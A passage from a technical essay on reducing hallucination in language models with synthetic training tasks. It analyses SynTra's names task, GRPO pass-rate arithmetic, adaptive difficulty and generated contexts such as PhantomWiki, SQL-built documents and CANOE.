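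Jones and colleagues also compared the outputs with answers that people had written. On MS MARCO, Orca's score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, rose from 25.3 to 29.7 with learned vectors and reference data, which they take as further evidence of less hallucination. I doubt that it is, because full fine-tuning on names alone raised the same score to 28.8 while the hallucination rate, as judged by GPT-4, almost doubled. *Orca 2* (2023), a report on Orca's successor, notes that the human answers in MS MARCO are mostly brief, so a model could raise its score just by giving shorter answers. The average length of the outputs would help settle this, but Jones and colleagues don't report it.

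### The judge and the system message

The main result therefore depends on GPT-4's judgments, and nobody outside the project can examine how it reached them, because the prompt Jones and colleagues used is proprietary. The prompt resembles those used to test commercial systems. The absolute figures clearly depend on its wording, since their first prompt put them below 3 percent. Comparing two versions of a model under the same prompt is safer, but the prompt may still favor certain writing styles, and Jones and colleagues report no check of GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

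*Orca 2* partly supports the baseline figures. Using GPT-4 as the judge, it reports an average hallucination rate of 22.7 percent for the original Orca on the same three datasets, not far from the 25.8 percent in the SynTra paper. But the two papers share several authors, including Jones and Palangi, so this is not an independent check.

*Orca 2* also reports a result that makes SynTra's gains harder to interpret. When a written system message told the 13-billion-parameter Orca 2 model to be cautious, its average hallucination rate rose from 11.0 to 29.0 percent, and its rate on QMSum rose from 11.7 to 48.9 percent. The paper found that the model sometimes extrapolated from the context while reasoning, then put its conclusions in the summary. These conclusions were often true, but the source did not support them.

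So changing only the written system message moved the average by 18 points, more than twice the 7.5 points that Orca gained from SynTra. Jones and colleagues included the instruction to use only the provided context in their baseline, but they report results with only one written system message. That message described the model as "helpful, honest, and conservative", and "conservative" is close to "cautious". Orca may not react to such wording as its successor did, but a fairer test would have compared the learned vectors with the best of several written messages.

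### One task, and the models of 2023

Jones and colleagues trained on only one synthetic task, so their experiment cannot show why the training worked. In the November 2023 version, they admit that "we do not know what properties causally reduce hallucination", and suggest that models probably invent names for some of the same reasons that they invent details in summaries. The conference version omits this passage. They could have tested the idea by training on the sentence-splicing task they had dropped, which models often fail without making anything up. If this had reduced hallucination just as much, the benefit would not have depended on the invented names.

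The conference version adds two more models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, but leaves out GPT-4's verdicts on them to save resources. The learned vectors reduced the smaller model's ungrounded entities by about a fifth and its grounded ones by 6 percent. The larger model lost half of its ungrounded entities, but also 38 percent of its grounded ones. Jones and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those for Orca and Vicuna, but the larger model lost so many supported details that, to a large extent, it just wrote less.

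No one seems to have replicated the result on newer models, and better general training soon reduced hallucination far more on the same kinds of documents. *Orca 2* reports that its 13-billion-parameter model hallucinated in 9.7 percent of ACI-Bench notes, compared with 42.7 percent for the original Orca under the same judge. *AgentInstruct* (2024) reports 4.2 percent on 120 ACI-Bench conversations for Orca-3, which has only 7 billion parameters. Orca-3 was trained on about 25.8 million prompts with answers, covering skills from summarizing to mathematics. The test sets and judge prompts may differ between these papers, so the figures are only roughly comparable with SynTra's 28.6 percent. But Orca-3 has much less room to improve than the original Orca had, and it is unknown whether training on lists of names would help it at all.

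## How often the model should fail

Jones and colleagues want a synthetic task on which the model hallucinates "frequently", but they give no figure. The right figure depends on the training method. A model that fails every time can still learn from supervised fine-tuning, but it learns nothing from GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used.

### Learning from supplied answers

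In supervised fine-tuning, the training data contains the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to find it. The model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Training pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives that token, so the model learns most from the tokens it gets most wrong. For example, if the correct token after "Elena" is "Ortiz", the push is 0.98 when the model gives "Ortiz" a 2 percent chance and 0.02 when it gives it a 98 percent chance.

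A very low pass rate can also make a model look further from the right answer than it is. A model that gets each token right 88 percent of the time would write a 35-token answer correctly only about 1 percent of the time. Vicuna and Orca both started below 1 percent on exact match, and supervised training improved both on the names task.

### Groups that give no signal

When answers are graded pass or fail, GRPO learns only from groups of answers with at least one pass and at least one fail. The computation used on other groups is wasted.

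The chance of a mixed group follows from the pass rate p, the probability that a single answer passes the check. If the model writes n answers independently, all of them pass with probability pⁿ, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. What remains is the chance of a mixed group:

P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a pass rate of 0.5, eight answers all pass with probability 1 in 256 and all fail with the same probability, so the group is mixed, with at least one pass and one failure, with probability 0.99. At a pass rate of 0.01, all eight answers fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, so the group is mixed with probability 0.08.

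| Pass rate | Mixed, groups of 8 | Mixed, groups of 16 | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 0.010 |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 0.048 |
| 17% | 77% | 95% | 0.141 |
| 50% | 99% | >99% | 0.250 |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 0.090 |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 0.010 |

Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but they require more answers. At a 1 percent pass rate, doubling the group size from 8 to 16 answers nearly doubles the chance of a mixed group, so the number of mixed groups per answer hardly changes. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and generates new ones until it has enough mixed groups. With groups of eight, it would need about 104 answers per mixed group at a 1 percent pass rate and about 10 at a 17 percent pass rate.

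The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so an average pass rate over many prompts can be misleading. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B attempted 37,970 math problems eight times each. For 51.4 percent of the problems, the eight attempts were all right or all wrong. The model's accuracy on separate test problems was 37.5 percent. If every problem in the pool had that pass rate, the attempts would be all right or all wrong for only about 2 percent of them. The pool evidently contained many problems that were far too easy or far too hard for this model.

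### The names task under two checks

Jones and colleagues did not use GRPO, but their measurements show roughly how many groups of eight answers would have contained both passes and failures. At a 1 percent pass rate on exact match, only about 8 of every 100 groups would be mixed in this way. At 17 percent on the membership check, about 77 would be. The prompts and answers are the same, so the choice of check alone would give nearly ten times as many groups useful for training.

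Both numbers are upper limits, because the measured rates were below 1 and below 17 percent, and differences between prompts can only lower the share of mixed groups. For example, a model that always passes 17 percent of the prompts and always fails the rest would produce no mixed groups. Names prompts all follow one template, so they probably vary less than a pool of math problems, but a letter with one matching name may well be easier than a letter with twelve.

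Because the membership check allows omissions, GRPO would reinforce short answers long before the model learned to write nothing. If each name in an answer has an independent 70 percent chance of being on the list, an answer with five names passes 17 percent of the time, while an answer with one name passes 70 percent of the time. Requiring an exact match avoids this problem but would give almost no training signal at first.

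A designer could get around this by fine-tuning the model on supplied answers until it sometimes passes exact match, and only then switching to GRPO. The designer could also make the task easier at first. At the same assumed 70 percent per name, asking for two names instead of five would raise the membership pass rate to 49 percent and would probably make exact match much easier too.

A third option is to give partial credit, for example for each correct name in the correct place. An empty answer would earn nothing when there are names to find, and two imperfect answers could still get different scores.

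### The factor p(1 − p)

Work on selecting training problems often uses a simpler measure than the chance of a mixed group. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) defines the "learnability" of a question as p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. This is the variance of a score that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It is zero when the model always passes or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. For a group of two answers, the chance that one passes and the other fails is twice the learnability, or 2p(1 − p).

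For larger groups, the better measure depends on whether training divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, the squared advantages in a group add up to (n − 1)p(1 − p) on average, according to *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026). *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that with the division, every mixed group has the same total. For example, if one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about +2.47 and the others get about −0.35 each. If four pass, they get about +0.94 each and the others −0.94. The squares add up to 7 in both cases.

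Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes GRPO more tolerant of hard tasks than p(1 − p) suggests. At a pass rate of 17 percent, p(1 − p) is 56 percent of its maximum, but the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is 78 percent of its maximum. Lopsided groups still produce smaller updates. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update is the average difference between the directions that favor passing and failing answers, multiplied by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.33 with one pass in eight and 0.5 with four.

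All of this assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that if a grader randomly misjudges 5 percent of answers, 34 percent of groups with eight correct answers will look mixed. For a model with a true pass rate of 99 percent, about 31 percent of all groups would look mixed purely because of grading errors, while only 8 percent would contain a real failure. A judge model that was good enough early in training could therefore supply mostly noise later, when real hallucinations are rare. A program that looks up names makes no random errors of this kind.

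### Which pass rate to aim for

Researchers disagree about the best target success rate. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) tried targets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on a number puzzle and got the best results with 0.5. Aiming for 0.3 selected too many problems that the model never solved, and aiming for 0.7 selected too many that it always solved. The formula alone doesn't explain the advantage of 0.5, since 94 percent of groups of eight would be mixed at either 0.3 or 0.7. *DRIFT* (2026) accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.8, a range chosen so that at least 80 percent of groups are mixed.

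Training changes the pass rate, which is a good argument for starting with prompts on the hard side. Ellison and colleagues compare a prompt whose pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 with one whose pass rate rises from 0.55 to 0.92. In groups of eight, the share of mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures, rises from 34 to 83 percent for the first prompt and falls from 99 to 49 percent for the second. The second prompt becomes less useful even though the model has improved more on it.

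They used this idea to choose math problems for Qwen3-1.7B. They first trained a copy of the model briefly on 512 problems, then favored problems that the copy had always failed before this training but solved at least sometimes afterward. The share of mixed groups in the main run rose from 45.8 to 60.7 percent, but accuracy rose only from 37.7 to 39.5 percent. Koyluoglu's method sorts problems by how often the untrained model solves them and keeps updating its estimate of which sets give varied scores. It removed between 55 and 96 percent of the unanimous groups, and the best accuracy rose from 41.6 to 42.9 percent. Avoiding wasted answers helps, but accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to the share of mixed groups.

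### Tasks with a difficulty setting

A program that generates its own prompts can make the next one harder instead of searching a fixed pool for a suitable one. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025, introduced 400 artificial tasks that work this way. Each has a problem generator with numbered difficulty levels and a program that scores the answers. In the sorting task, for example, a list at level d has about 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers.

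Every task starts at level 0. When the model's accuracy at the highest level in use reaches 90 percent, the system adds the next level. Problems come from at most the four highest levels, so the easiest ones gradually drop out. Before deciding whether to add a level, the system waits until the number of attempts is at least eight times the number of answers it samples per problem.

A threshold of 90 percent seems high, because at that pass rate only 57 percent of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. Once all four levels are in use, the model has reached 90 percent on three of them, so RLVE favors easy problems. It partly compensates by using DAPO to discard groups with identical scores, and many of its tasks give partial credit. In sorting, the score for a list of the right length is the share of numbers in the correct position, raised to the tenth power. Nine correct positions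 out of ten give a score of 0.35, and five give 0.001. Two wrong answers can therefore differ in score, and dividing by the standard deviation lets even a small difference affect training.

Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty with fixed difficulty ranges on sorting and multiplication. When they used only levels 0 and 1, which in sorting means lists of about three numbers, the model mastered the task and the share of useful prompts fell to zero. A range of 0 to 100 kept some prompts useful but wasted most of the effort. That range is a weak comparison, though, since a list at level 100 would have more than 40,000 numbers. The range of 0 to 20 is a much better comparison because it matched the levels in the test. Adaptive difficulty did about as well or better without that advantage.

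A single fixed range of difficulty levels is unlikely to suit many tasks at once. In one experiment with four models trained on 256 tasks together, the highest difficulty level in use after 400 steps ranged from 0 on some tasks to 12 on others. All four models did worse with a fixed range of 0 to 20 than with adaptive difficulty.

Zeng and colleagues took a model that had stopped improving on its original training data and trained it on all 400 tasks. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. A version that continued training on the old data, with more than three times the computation, gained 0.49 points. Adaptive difficulty may not account for all of the larger gain, because the tasks were also new, and in a separate experiment using more tasks also improved results. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and logic, so they don't show whether adaptive difficulty reduces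 hallucination.

The names task would be easy to adapt. A program could start with two names from a list of ten and lengthen the list whenever the model does well. But the setting it adjusts would have to control how often the model makes up names, not just how difficult the task is. Long lists made GPT-4.1 leave presidents out, for instance. If longer lists mainly cause omissions, exact match will keep producing mixed groups, but the training will have less and less to do with made-up names.

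### Generating tasks that a model sometimes solves

Some tasks have no obvious difficulty setting, and a language model can write tasks whose difficulty nobody knows in advance. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs that generate puzzles at five difficulty levels. They kept a program only if Claude solved significantly fewer puzzles at higher levels, which often ruled out puzzles that it always or never solved. They made eight attempts at each of about 100 topics, and 418 programs passed this and other checks. However, they then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a puzzle that Claude solves half the time may be too hard for a smaller model. They trained it with DAPO, which discards such puzzles, but only after the model has tried them.

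In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (June 2026), Wolf, Watts and colleagues instead trained the task writer. They wanted valid tasks that a particular model, the solver, gets right one, two or three times in eight attempts. For coding puzzles, validity includes a check that the code runs. Testing every candidate eight times during training would take a lot of compute, so they collected the solver's results once and trained a small classifier to predict whether a new task would fall in that range. The classifier's input is the internal state of a frozen language model as it processes the task. They then trained the task writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding valid tasks with a high predicted chance of falling in that range and penalizing invalid ones.

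The share of coding puzzles in the desired range rose from 10.1 to 20.0 percent for a solver with 3 billion parameters, and from 5.3 to 12.6 percent for one with 7 billion. Training with the smaller solver's actual results brought its share to only 14.0 percent and used 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 for the classifier. These labels are noisy, since a puzzle with a true pass rate of 50 percent would still land in the desired range about 36 percent of the time. Wolf and colleagues also measure success mainly by the solver's pass rate, not by whether the solver improves from training on the puzzles.

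The task writer also became repetitive. For the smaller solver, the most common topic grew from 32 to about 74 percent of the puzzles, and most of the output was about sorting. Using the more pessimistic of two classifiers reduced that share only to 69 percent. Such a narrow set of tasks would be a concern for training against hallucination, because a model could learn accidental features of the tasks along with the intended lesson. A names generator avoids this particular problem because a fixed program guarantees valid prompts and its designer decides how they vary.

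### Failure rates change with the model

A task's failure rate depends on the model attempting it. Before any training, the same task writer produced nearly twice as many suitable puzzles for the 3-billion-parameter solver as for the larger one. The rate usually falls as models improve, so a task that worked well in 2023 may be useless now.

Tests of retrieval from long texts show how quickly models can stop failing a task. In OpenAI's MRCR test, the model has to retrieve one particular instance from a long artificial conversation containing several similar requests (LLM Stats, *OpenAI-MRCR*). In September 2025, Mai and Attia (2025) included MRCR among the five tests in *HELM Long Context* and noted that many of the five still left models room to improve. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a version with eight similar items in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text, and 96.3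 percent at up to a million tokens, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent (Küstür, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*).

Progress has been uneven. The website CodingFleet lists 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on the eight-item MRCR test at a million tokens, but only 32.2 percent for its successor, Opus 4.7. Rankings depend on the test. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 26.3 percent on MRCR against GPT-5.5's 74.0 percent, but it led by 89 to 74 percent on another test with eight hidden items. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns that MRCR scores from different sources are not directly comparable, so small differences between these figures mean little.

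In MRCR, the model has to retrieve one item out of several similar ones, while in the names task it has to retrieve up to five, so a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. But a list of 100 names is only about 700 tokens long if each name takes seven, so GPT-6 Astra probably wouldn't invent names often. At a pass rate of 99.9 percent, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight would contain both passes and failures, and supervised fine-tuning would have little to correct.

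No current model seems to have a published score on the names task, and today's smaller models could still fail it often enough to learn from it. The failure rate would be easy to measure, since a few thousand answers on lists of different lengths would give a good estimate of the pass rate under each check, and nobody would have to read them.

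## Contexts generated entirely by a program

A list of 100 random names is about the simplest context that a program can generate. Programs can also produce pages of numbers, a fictional community with its families and friendships, or a stack of documents based on a database. These richer contexts are hard enough that stronger models still make mistakes. In each case, the program has the facts before it writes them into the prompt, so it can compute the correct answer without reading the text, and nobody has to label anything.

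Since 2024, several groups have trained models on such tasks and found improvements on real documents. However, they mostly report accuracy, which can rise while hallucination gets worse. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, says it can't find the answer to 30, and makes up answers to the other 20. If after training it answers 60 correctly, says it can't find the answer to 5, and makes up answers to 35, its accuracy has risen by 10 points and its hallucination rate by 15.

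### Looking up numbers

*From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, trained two models to look up numbers. A program generates 85 numbered "dictionaries", each with three or four key-value pairs of random integers, such as "2931: 8364". The query asks for the value of one key and the dictionary that contains the key. Each prompt has roughly 300 pairs and is about 3,900 tokens long.

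This was hard enough for Mistral 7B, a small open model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo already got about 99 percent of the answers right, so for that model the researchers made each key a group of several numbers. The query lists the numbers in a different order, and other keys share some of them. To find the key that contains 616, 141 and 623, for example, the model has to reject one that contains 623, 141 and 997.

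The models learned from supplied answers, so the wording of those answers mattered. "The value of key 2931 is 8364 and it is in Dictionary [32]" and "8364 is the value of key 2931 in dictionary 32" are both correct, but fine-tuning on the first penalizes a model for starting to write the second. The researchers therefore added a template to the prompt, with blanks for the value and the dictionary. The model could then predict the fixed words easily, so it mostly had to learn which numbers to fill in. Asking for the first five names in order serves the same purpose. Models trained with the template did better on real questions than models trained without it.

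The training sets had only 350 prompts for Mistral and 150 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 100,000 for the names task. The researchers then tested the models on real questions, each with 20 documents of which only one contained the answer. Before training, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when that document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. Training made its accuracy more even across positions, with a gain of 10.5 percent when the document was tenth, though the exact size of this gain is uncertain because there were only 200 questions for each position. Both models also did better than copies trained on a similar amount of the real question-answering data, even though the synthetic task has no words to interpret. However, the real dataset had only one- or two-word answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to expand into sentences for training.

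The gain disappeared when the other 19 documents were relevant to the question but did not contain the answer. In the main test, those documents were unrelated to the question, so the model could rule them out by topic. Search results are usually more like the harder test, and a passage that almost answers the question seems especially likely to cause a grounding error. The number task apparently taught the models to find a match anywhere in a long prompt, but not to distinguish a correct match from one that is close but wrong.

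The researchers also compared their data with three other datasets for training models on long documents. They fine-tuned Mistral on about the same amount of each and gave it general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which it had to answer from memory. These are the percentages it got right:

| Training data | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.6 | 11.6 |
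| Number dictionaries, with template | 47.7 | 12.0 |
| MultidocQA | 45.2 | 8.7 |
| IN2 | 45.4 | 9.8 |
| Needle in a haystack | 41.3 | 4.9 |

*From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* treats these drops as a sign of hallucination. It attributes them to the facts in the other datasets, because earlier work had found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages models to make things up. Random integers avoid that risk. But the scores count only correct answers, so they don't distinguish an invented answer from "I don't know" or from a correct answer in a form that the scoring program missed. The explanation also fits the last row poorly. A needle-in-a-haystack prompt hides one piece of information in a long text and asks for it, and it isn't obvious why this would teach a model more new facts than questions about whole sets of documents. The experiment shows that number dictionaries left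 Mistral's recall intact while the alternatives damaged it, but not how often any of these models hallucinated.

### Questions about people who don't exist

Many real questions take several steps to answer, and a model can go wrong at each step. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?"

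PhantomWiki is a program that generates a small world of people with relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies, and fills in templates to write a short encyclopedia-style article about each person. Grammar rules build questions by nesting one relation inside another, and a logic program computes every correct answer from the stored relations. The model receives all the articles and has to follow the relations from one article to the next. Kabra and colleagues used PhantomWiki to generate 34 worlds of 25 people, 31 for training and three for testing. Each world had 330 questions, which required between one and nine articles to answer.

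A question can have several answers, since a person may have more than one nephew, so a program scores each response by F1. This measure combines precision, the share of the given names that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct names that were given:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 gives partial credit, which helps GRPO, but it is a poor reward for discouraging invention. If there are two nephews and the model names only one, it scores 0.67. If it names both and adds a person who doesn't exist, it scores 0.80. When the model has one nephew right, guessing the second raises its expected score if the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct. Exact match would score both imperfect answers zero. Checking that every named person appears in the articles would fail only the answer with the invented person, and it would be easy because the articles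 mention so few people.

Kabra and colleagues also used three other generators and rewarded only answers that exactly matched the correct one. GSM-Infinite turns a random chain of arithmetic operations into a word problem. The other two produce questions about how two people in an invented family are related and about which characters in a puzzle are lying. They trained four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from each generator. They used GRPO without a penalty for departing from the original model, so they had no equivalent of the reference prompts in SynTra.

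They then tested the models on five sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages, with irrelevant passages mixed in. All four models improved on all five sets. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, gained between 56 and 131 percent in F1 after training on PhantomWiki. Those percentages are large partly because it started low, at 0.14 on the MuSiQue question set and 0.36 on HotpotQA. Its scores kept rising as it trained on more synthetic questions.

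Some of the improvement could come from learning to present answers correctly. The scoring program reads only what the model puts between two answer tags, so a model that omits the tags gets no credit even if its reasoning is right. As a control, Kabra and colleagues trained the models with a reward only for using the tags. This raised the HotpotQA score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 0.02 to 0.43, so much of that model's apparent gain in reasoning came from better formatting.

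They conclude that the Qwen3 models gained nothing from formatting, but this is less clear for the larger one. The table combines the control with a comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on GSM-Infinite:

| Model and training | GSM-Infinite accuracy | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, original | 2% | 0.36 |
| Reward for answer tags only | not reported | 0.38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77% | 0.40 |
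| Reinforcement learning | 65% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 14% | 0.59 |
| Reward for answer tags only | not reported | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77% | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 0.67 |

The HotpotQA scores have a standard error of about 0.02. Training on word problems clearly raised scores more than training on tags for Qwen3-0.6B. For Qwen3-1.7B, its lead was only about 0.03, which could be due to chance.

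Supervised fine-tuning taught both models to solve the word problems but improved their HotpotQA results little or not at all. On the smaller model, it scored higher than reinforcement learning on the word problems (77 percent versus 65 percent) but transferred less to HotpotQA. As with Orca, scores on the synthetic task poorly predicted which method would help on real documents.

Kabra and colleagues think that supervised fine-tuning overfits to the synthetic task. Their worked solutions all came from one generator, so a model could learn the style of the solutions along with the arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training reinforces the ones that reach the right answer. But supervised fine-tuning did transfer from the number dictionaries, where a few hundred answers were enough and each was a single sentence in a format that the prompt had already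 specified. Kabra and colleagues compared the two methods only on GSM-Infinite, which provides worked solutions, so it is unknown whether supervised fine-tuning on PhantomWiki would also have failed.

Two of their other results are more relevant to hallucination than the F1 scores are. One of the five question sets, CofCA, consists of Wikipedia-based questions that researchers rewrote so that memorized facts would no longer help. Improvement on this set suggests that the models got better at using the supplied text, and not just at recalling what they already knew. Kabra and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for the correct answers to intermediate steps and found them more often as training went on. This measure, which they call "groundedness", checks whether the right facts are present but does not detect invented ones, so a model could score higher simply by mentioning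 more names.

The benefits were less consistent for two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both started out stronger. Kabra and colleagues also had too little memory to sample 16 answers per question for these models, so they sampled only eight or four, and smaller groups are less likely to contain both good and bad answers. Real training questions worked better than synthetic ones, but PhantomWiki can supply any number of new questions at almost no cost.

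### A database that computes the answer

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using generated contexts to train an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. Part of the training was meant to keep answers faithful to the context, especially contexts longer than 32,000 tokens. This part used two kinds of task, one with judge models and one without.

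In the first, the model writes a long answer about real documents, such as a summary or a list of pros and cons. Some prompts contain one document, and others combine 2 to 40 on the same topic. One judge checks that the answer addresses every part of the request, and another checks that the context supports every claim. The first judge matters because a model could satisfy the second by claiming very little, just as an empty answer passes the membership check on the names task.

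Reflection AI found that judges become less reliable as the context gets longer. A judge has to search the same documents as the model it is judging, so it can miss a supporting sentence and penalize a true claim. The company therefore built a second set of tasks around SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

A database engine first runs a query, which produces the correct answer and identifies the facts that support it. The pipeline then writes those facts into documents, along with other facts as distractors. The model sees only the documents and the question, and a fixed rule compares its answer with the engine's. This check takes the same small amount of work however long the documents are.

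Reflection AI designs tasks by matching each part of a database query to the work a model must do to answer it. Suppose a database records ships, cargoes and crews, and the question is who captained the ship that brought the most grain into Riga in March. The first part of the query selects the March grain deliveries to Riga, which the model must find among many others. The next part ranks the ships by grain tonnage, which requires comparison. The last part looks up the captain of the top-ranked ship, which the model can't do until it has identified that ship. Each selection in a query adds something to find, each total or ranking adds reasoning, and each lookup that depends on an earlier result adds a step to the chain.

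The answer always matches the database, but it is correct for the prompt only if the documents state the facts correctly. If the pipeline left out one grain delivery, or a distractor added one, the model could answer correctly from the documents and still receive no reward.

*Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes TableLong, a pipeline that collects more than 10,000 real tables and puts up to 30 of them in a prompt of up to 32,000 tokens. A language model writes both an SQL query and the question in ordinary English, and the database engine runs the query to get the answer. If the English question means something slightly different from the query, the label is wrong for the question that the model being trained sees, even though the engine ran the query correctly.

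A wrong answer on such tasks is often not a hallucination. If the model overlooks a delivery and names the captain of another ship, that person is in the documents, so the answer would pass a check for whether it appears there. The same check can also reject correct answers. If the documents mention deliveries of 1,200 and 900 tonnes, the correct total of 2,100 may not appear in them. Comparing an answer of 2,300 with the correct total shows that it is wrong, but not whether the model made it up, added badly or included a delivery to the wrong port. Training on these tasks teaches a model to find and combine facts accurately, which should prevent some grounding errors, but the reward doesn't distinguish those errors from other mistakes.

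Reflection AI's reported result for this training is also an accuracy score. After reinforcement learning that included both kinds of task, Beam answered 67 percent of LongBench-v2 questions correctly. LongBench-v2 is a multiple-choice test about long texts, so a model can pick a wrong answer but cannot invent one.

It is hard to tell how much of Beam's gain in accuracy came from the faithfulness tasks. Reflection AI first trained two versions of Beam, one for coding, mathematics and using tools, and another for qualities such as faithfulness and safety. It then trained a final model to imitate both. The version trained on the faithfulness tasks scored 63.1 percent on LongBench-v2, and the final model scored 66.8, so some of the final score came from elsewhere. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several long documents, the faithfulness version scored 78.0 percent and the coding version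 66.3. The long-document tasks may well explain part of that gap, but the two versions differed in most of their other training too.

Reflection AI does not report whether the SQL tasks reduced grounding errors. The hallucination rates in its report come from a different training task, in which the model answers factual questions from memory and earns half credit for declining to answer. Reflection AI found that this training made the model give fewer wrong answers without teaching it new facts.

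### Needles that protect an existing skill

Generated tasks can also help a model keep an ability while it trains on something else. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents 22,965 long-document exercises of nine kinds, from finding a single fact to ranking and summarizing. About 4,000 are needle-in-a-haystack samples with an exact-match reward. The paper calls these samples a "calibration anchor" that helps the model retain basic retrieval while it learns harder skills.

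GRPO suits this purpose because a sample doesn't change the model when every attempt finds the needle. If other training starts to damage retrieval, some attempts will fail, and the same sample will begin to correct the model. The drawback is the computation spent on long prompts that usually don't change the model. Lv and colleagues accepted many easy samples in general; a 4-billion-parameter model solved about 31 percent of their exercises in all eight attempts.

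Training on the full set with GRPO raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B on six long-document benchmarks from 60.1 to 69.8. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 53.0 to 62.2 after training on 8,000 of the exercises. These are again accuracy scores, and they reflect the whole mixture of exercises. Most of the smaller model's improvement came only after Lv and colleagues added exercises in multi-step reasoning and remembering earlier context, which raised its score on the retrieval test MRCR from 40.7 to 67.5. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the needle samples, so it is unclear whether retrieval would have suffered without them.

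There was no sign of the damage that needle training did to Mistral's recall. The larger model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose slightly, from 80.2 to 81.0. But Mistral trained only on needles and learned from supplied answers, while this model learned by reinforcement and needles made up about a sixth of its data. MMLU-Pro is also a multiple-choice test, so it requires less recall than TriviaQA.

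Lv and colleagues are otherwise wary of artificial contexts. They argue that when a program assembles a prompt from short pieces and asks about a few of them, a model can learn to exploit paragraph boundaries or formatting instead of reading the text. Most of their synthetic exercises therefore use real books, papers and conversations, with only the questions and answers generated. The gains from PhantomWiki show that template-written text can still teach skills that carry over to real passages. But training on the number dictionaries stopped helping once the wrong documents resembled the right one, which is common in real documents.

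## Passages written around a known fact

A language model can write passages that read much more like real documents than text built from templates, but reading thousands of them to find the correct answers would be a lot of work. CANOE, a training method from Si and colleagues, avoids most of this work by choosing the answer first and having a language model write the passage around it. They trained three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters with it, then measured accuracy on questions and unsupported statements in summaries of real articles.

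### From a database entry to a question

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). Si and colleagues collected 30,762 triples about subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages, using 41 relations such as spouse, capital and employer. They gave a triple to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for a question whose answer was the object, such as "What is the country of origin of Super Mario?" In a separate request, they asked GPT-4o to describe the subject in about 150 words and mention the fact.

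The last entry in the triple, Japan, is the planted answer. A program checks the model's answer by comparing it with the planted one, which takes very little compute even though a language model wrote the passage. Generating the 10,000 training samples was a one-time step that took at least 20,000 requests to GPT-4o. Training then produced about 140,000 answers, seven per prompt in each of two passes through the data, which a judge model would otherwise have had to read.

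### Four kinds of passage

Each kind of passage invites a different mistake:

| Passage | Samples | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, with the answer stated outright | 2,000 | Overlooking the statement |
| Multi-step, with the answer at the end of a chain of facts | 2,000 | Stopping partway along the chain |
| Mixed, with up to three passages in random order | 1,000 | Taking the answer from the wrong passage |
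| Counterfactual, with a false answer in place of the true one | 5,000 | Giving the true answer from memory |

A multi-step passage follows a path of two to four triples. For example, Nintendo developed Super Mario, and Nintendo has its headquarters in Kyoto. The question would be "In which city does the developer of Super Mario have its headquarters?" GPT-4o was instructed not to name Nintendo in the question, so the model answering it has to find that link.

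The mixed passages come from different triples, so they mostly distract the model rather than contradict one another, although Si and colleagues call them "inconsistent".

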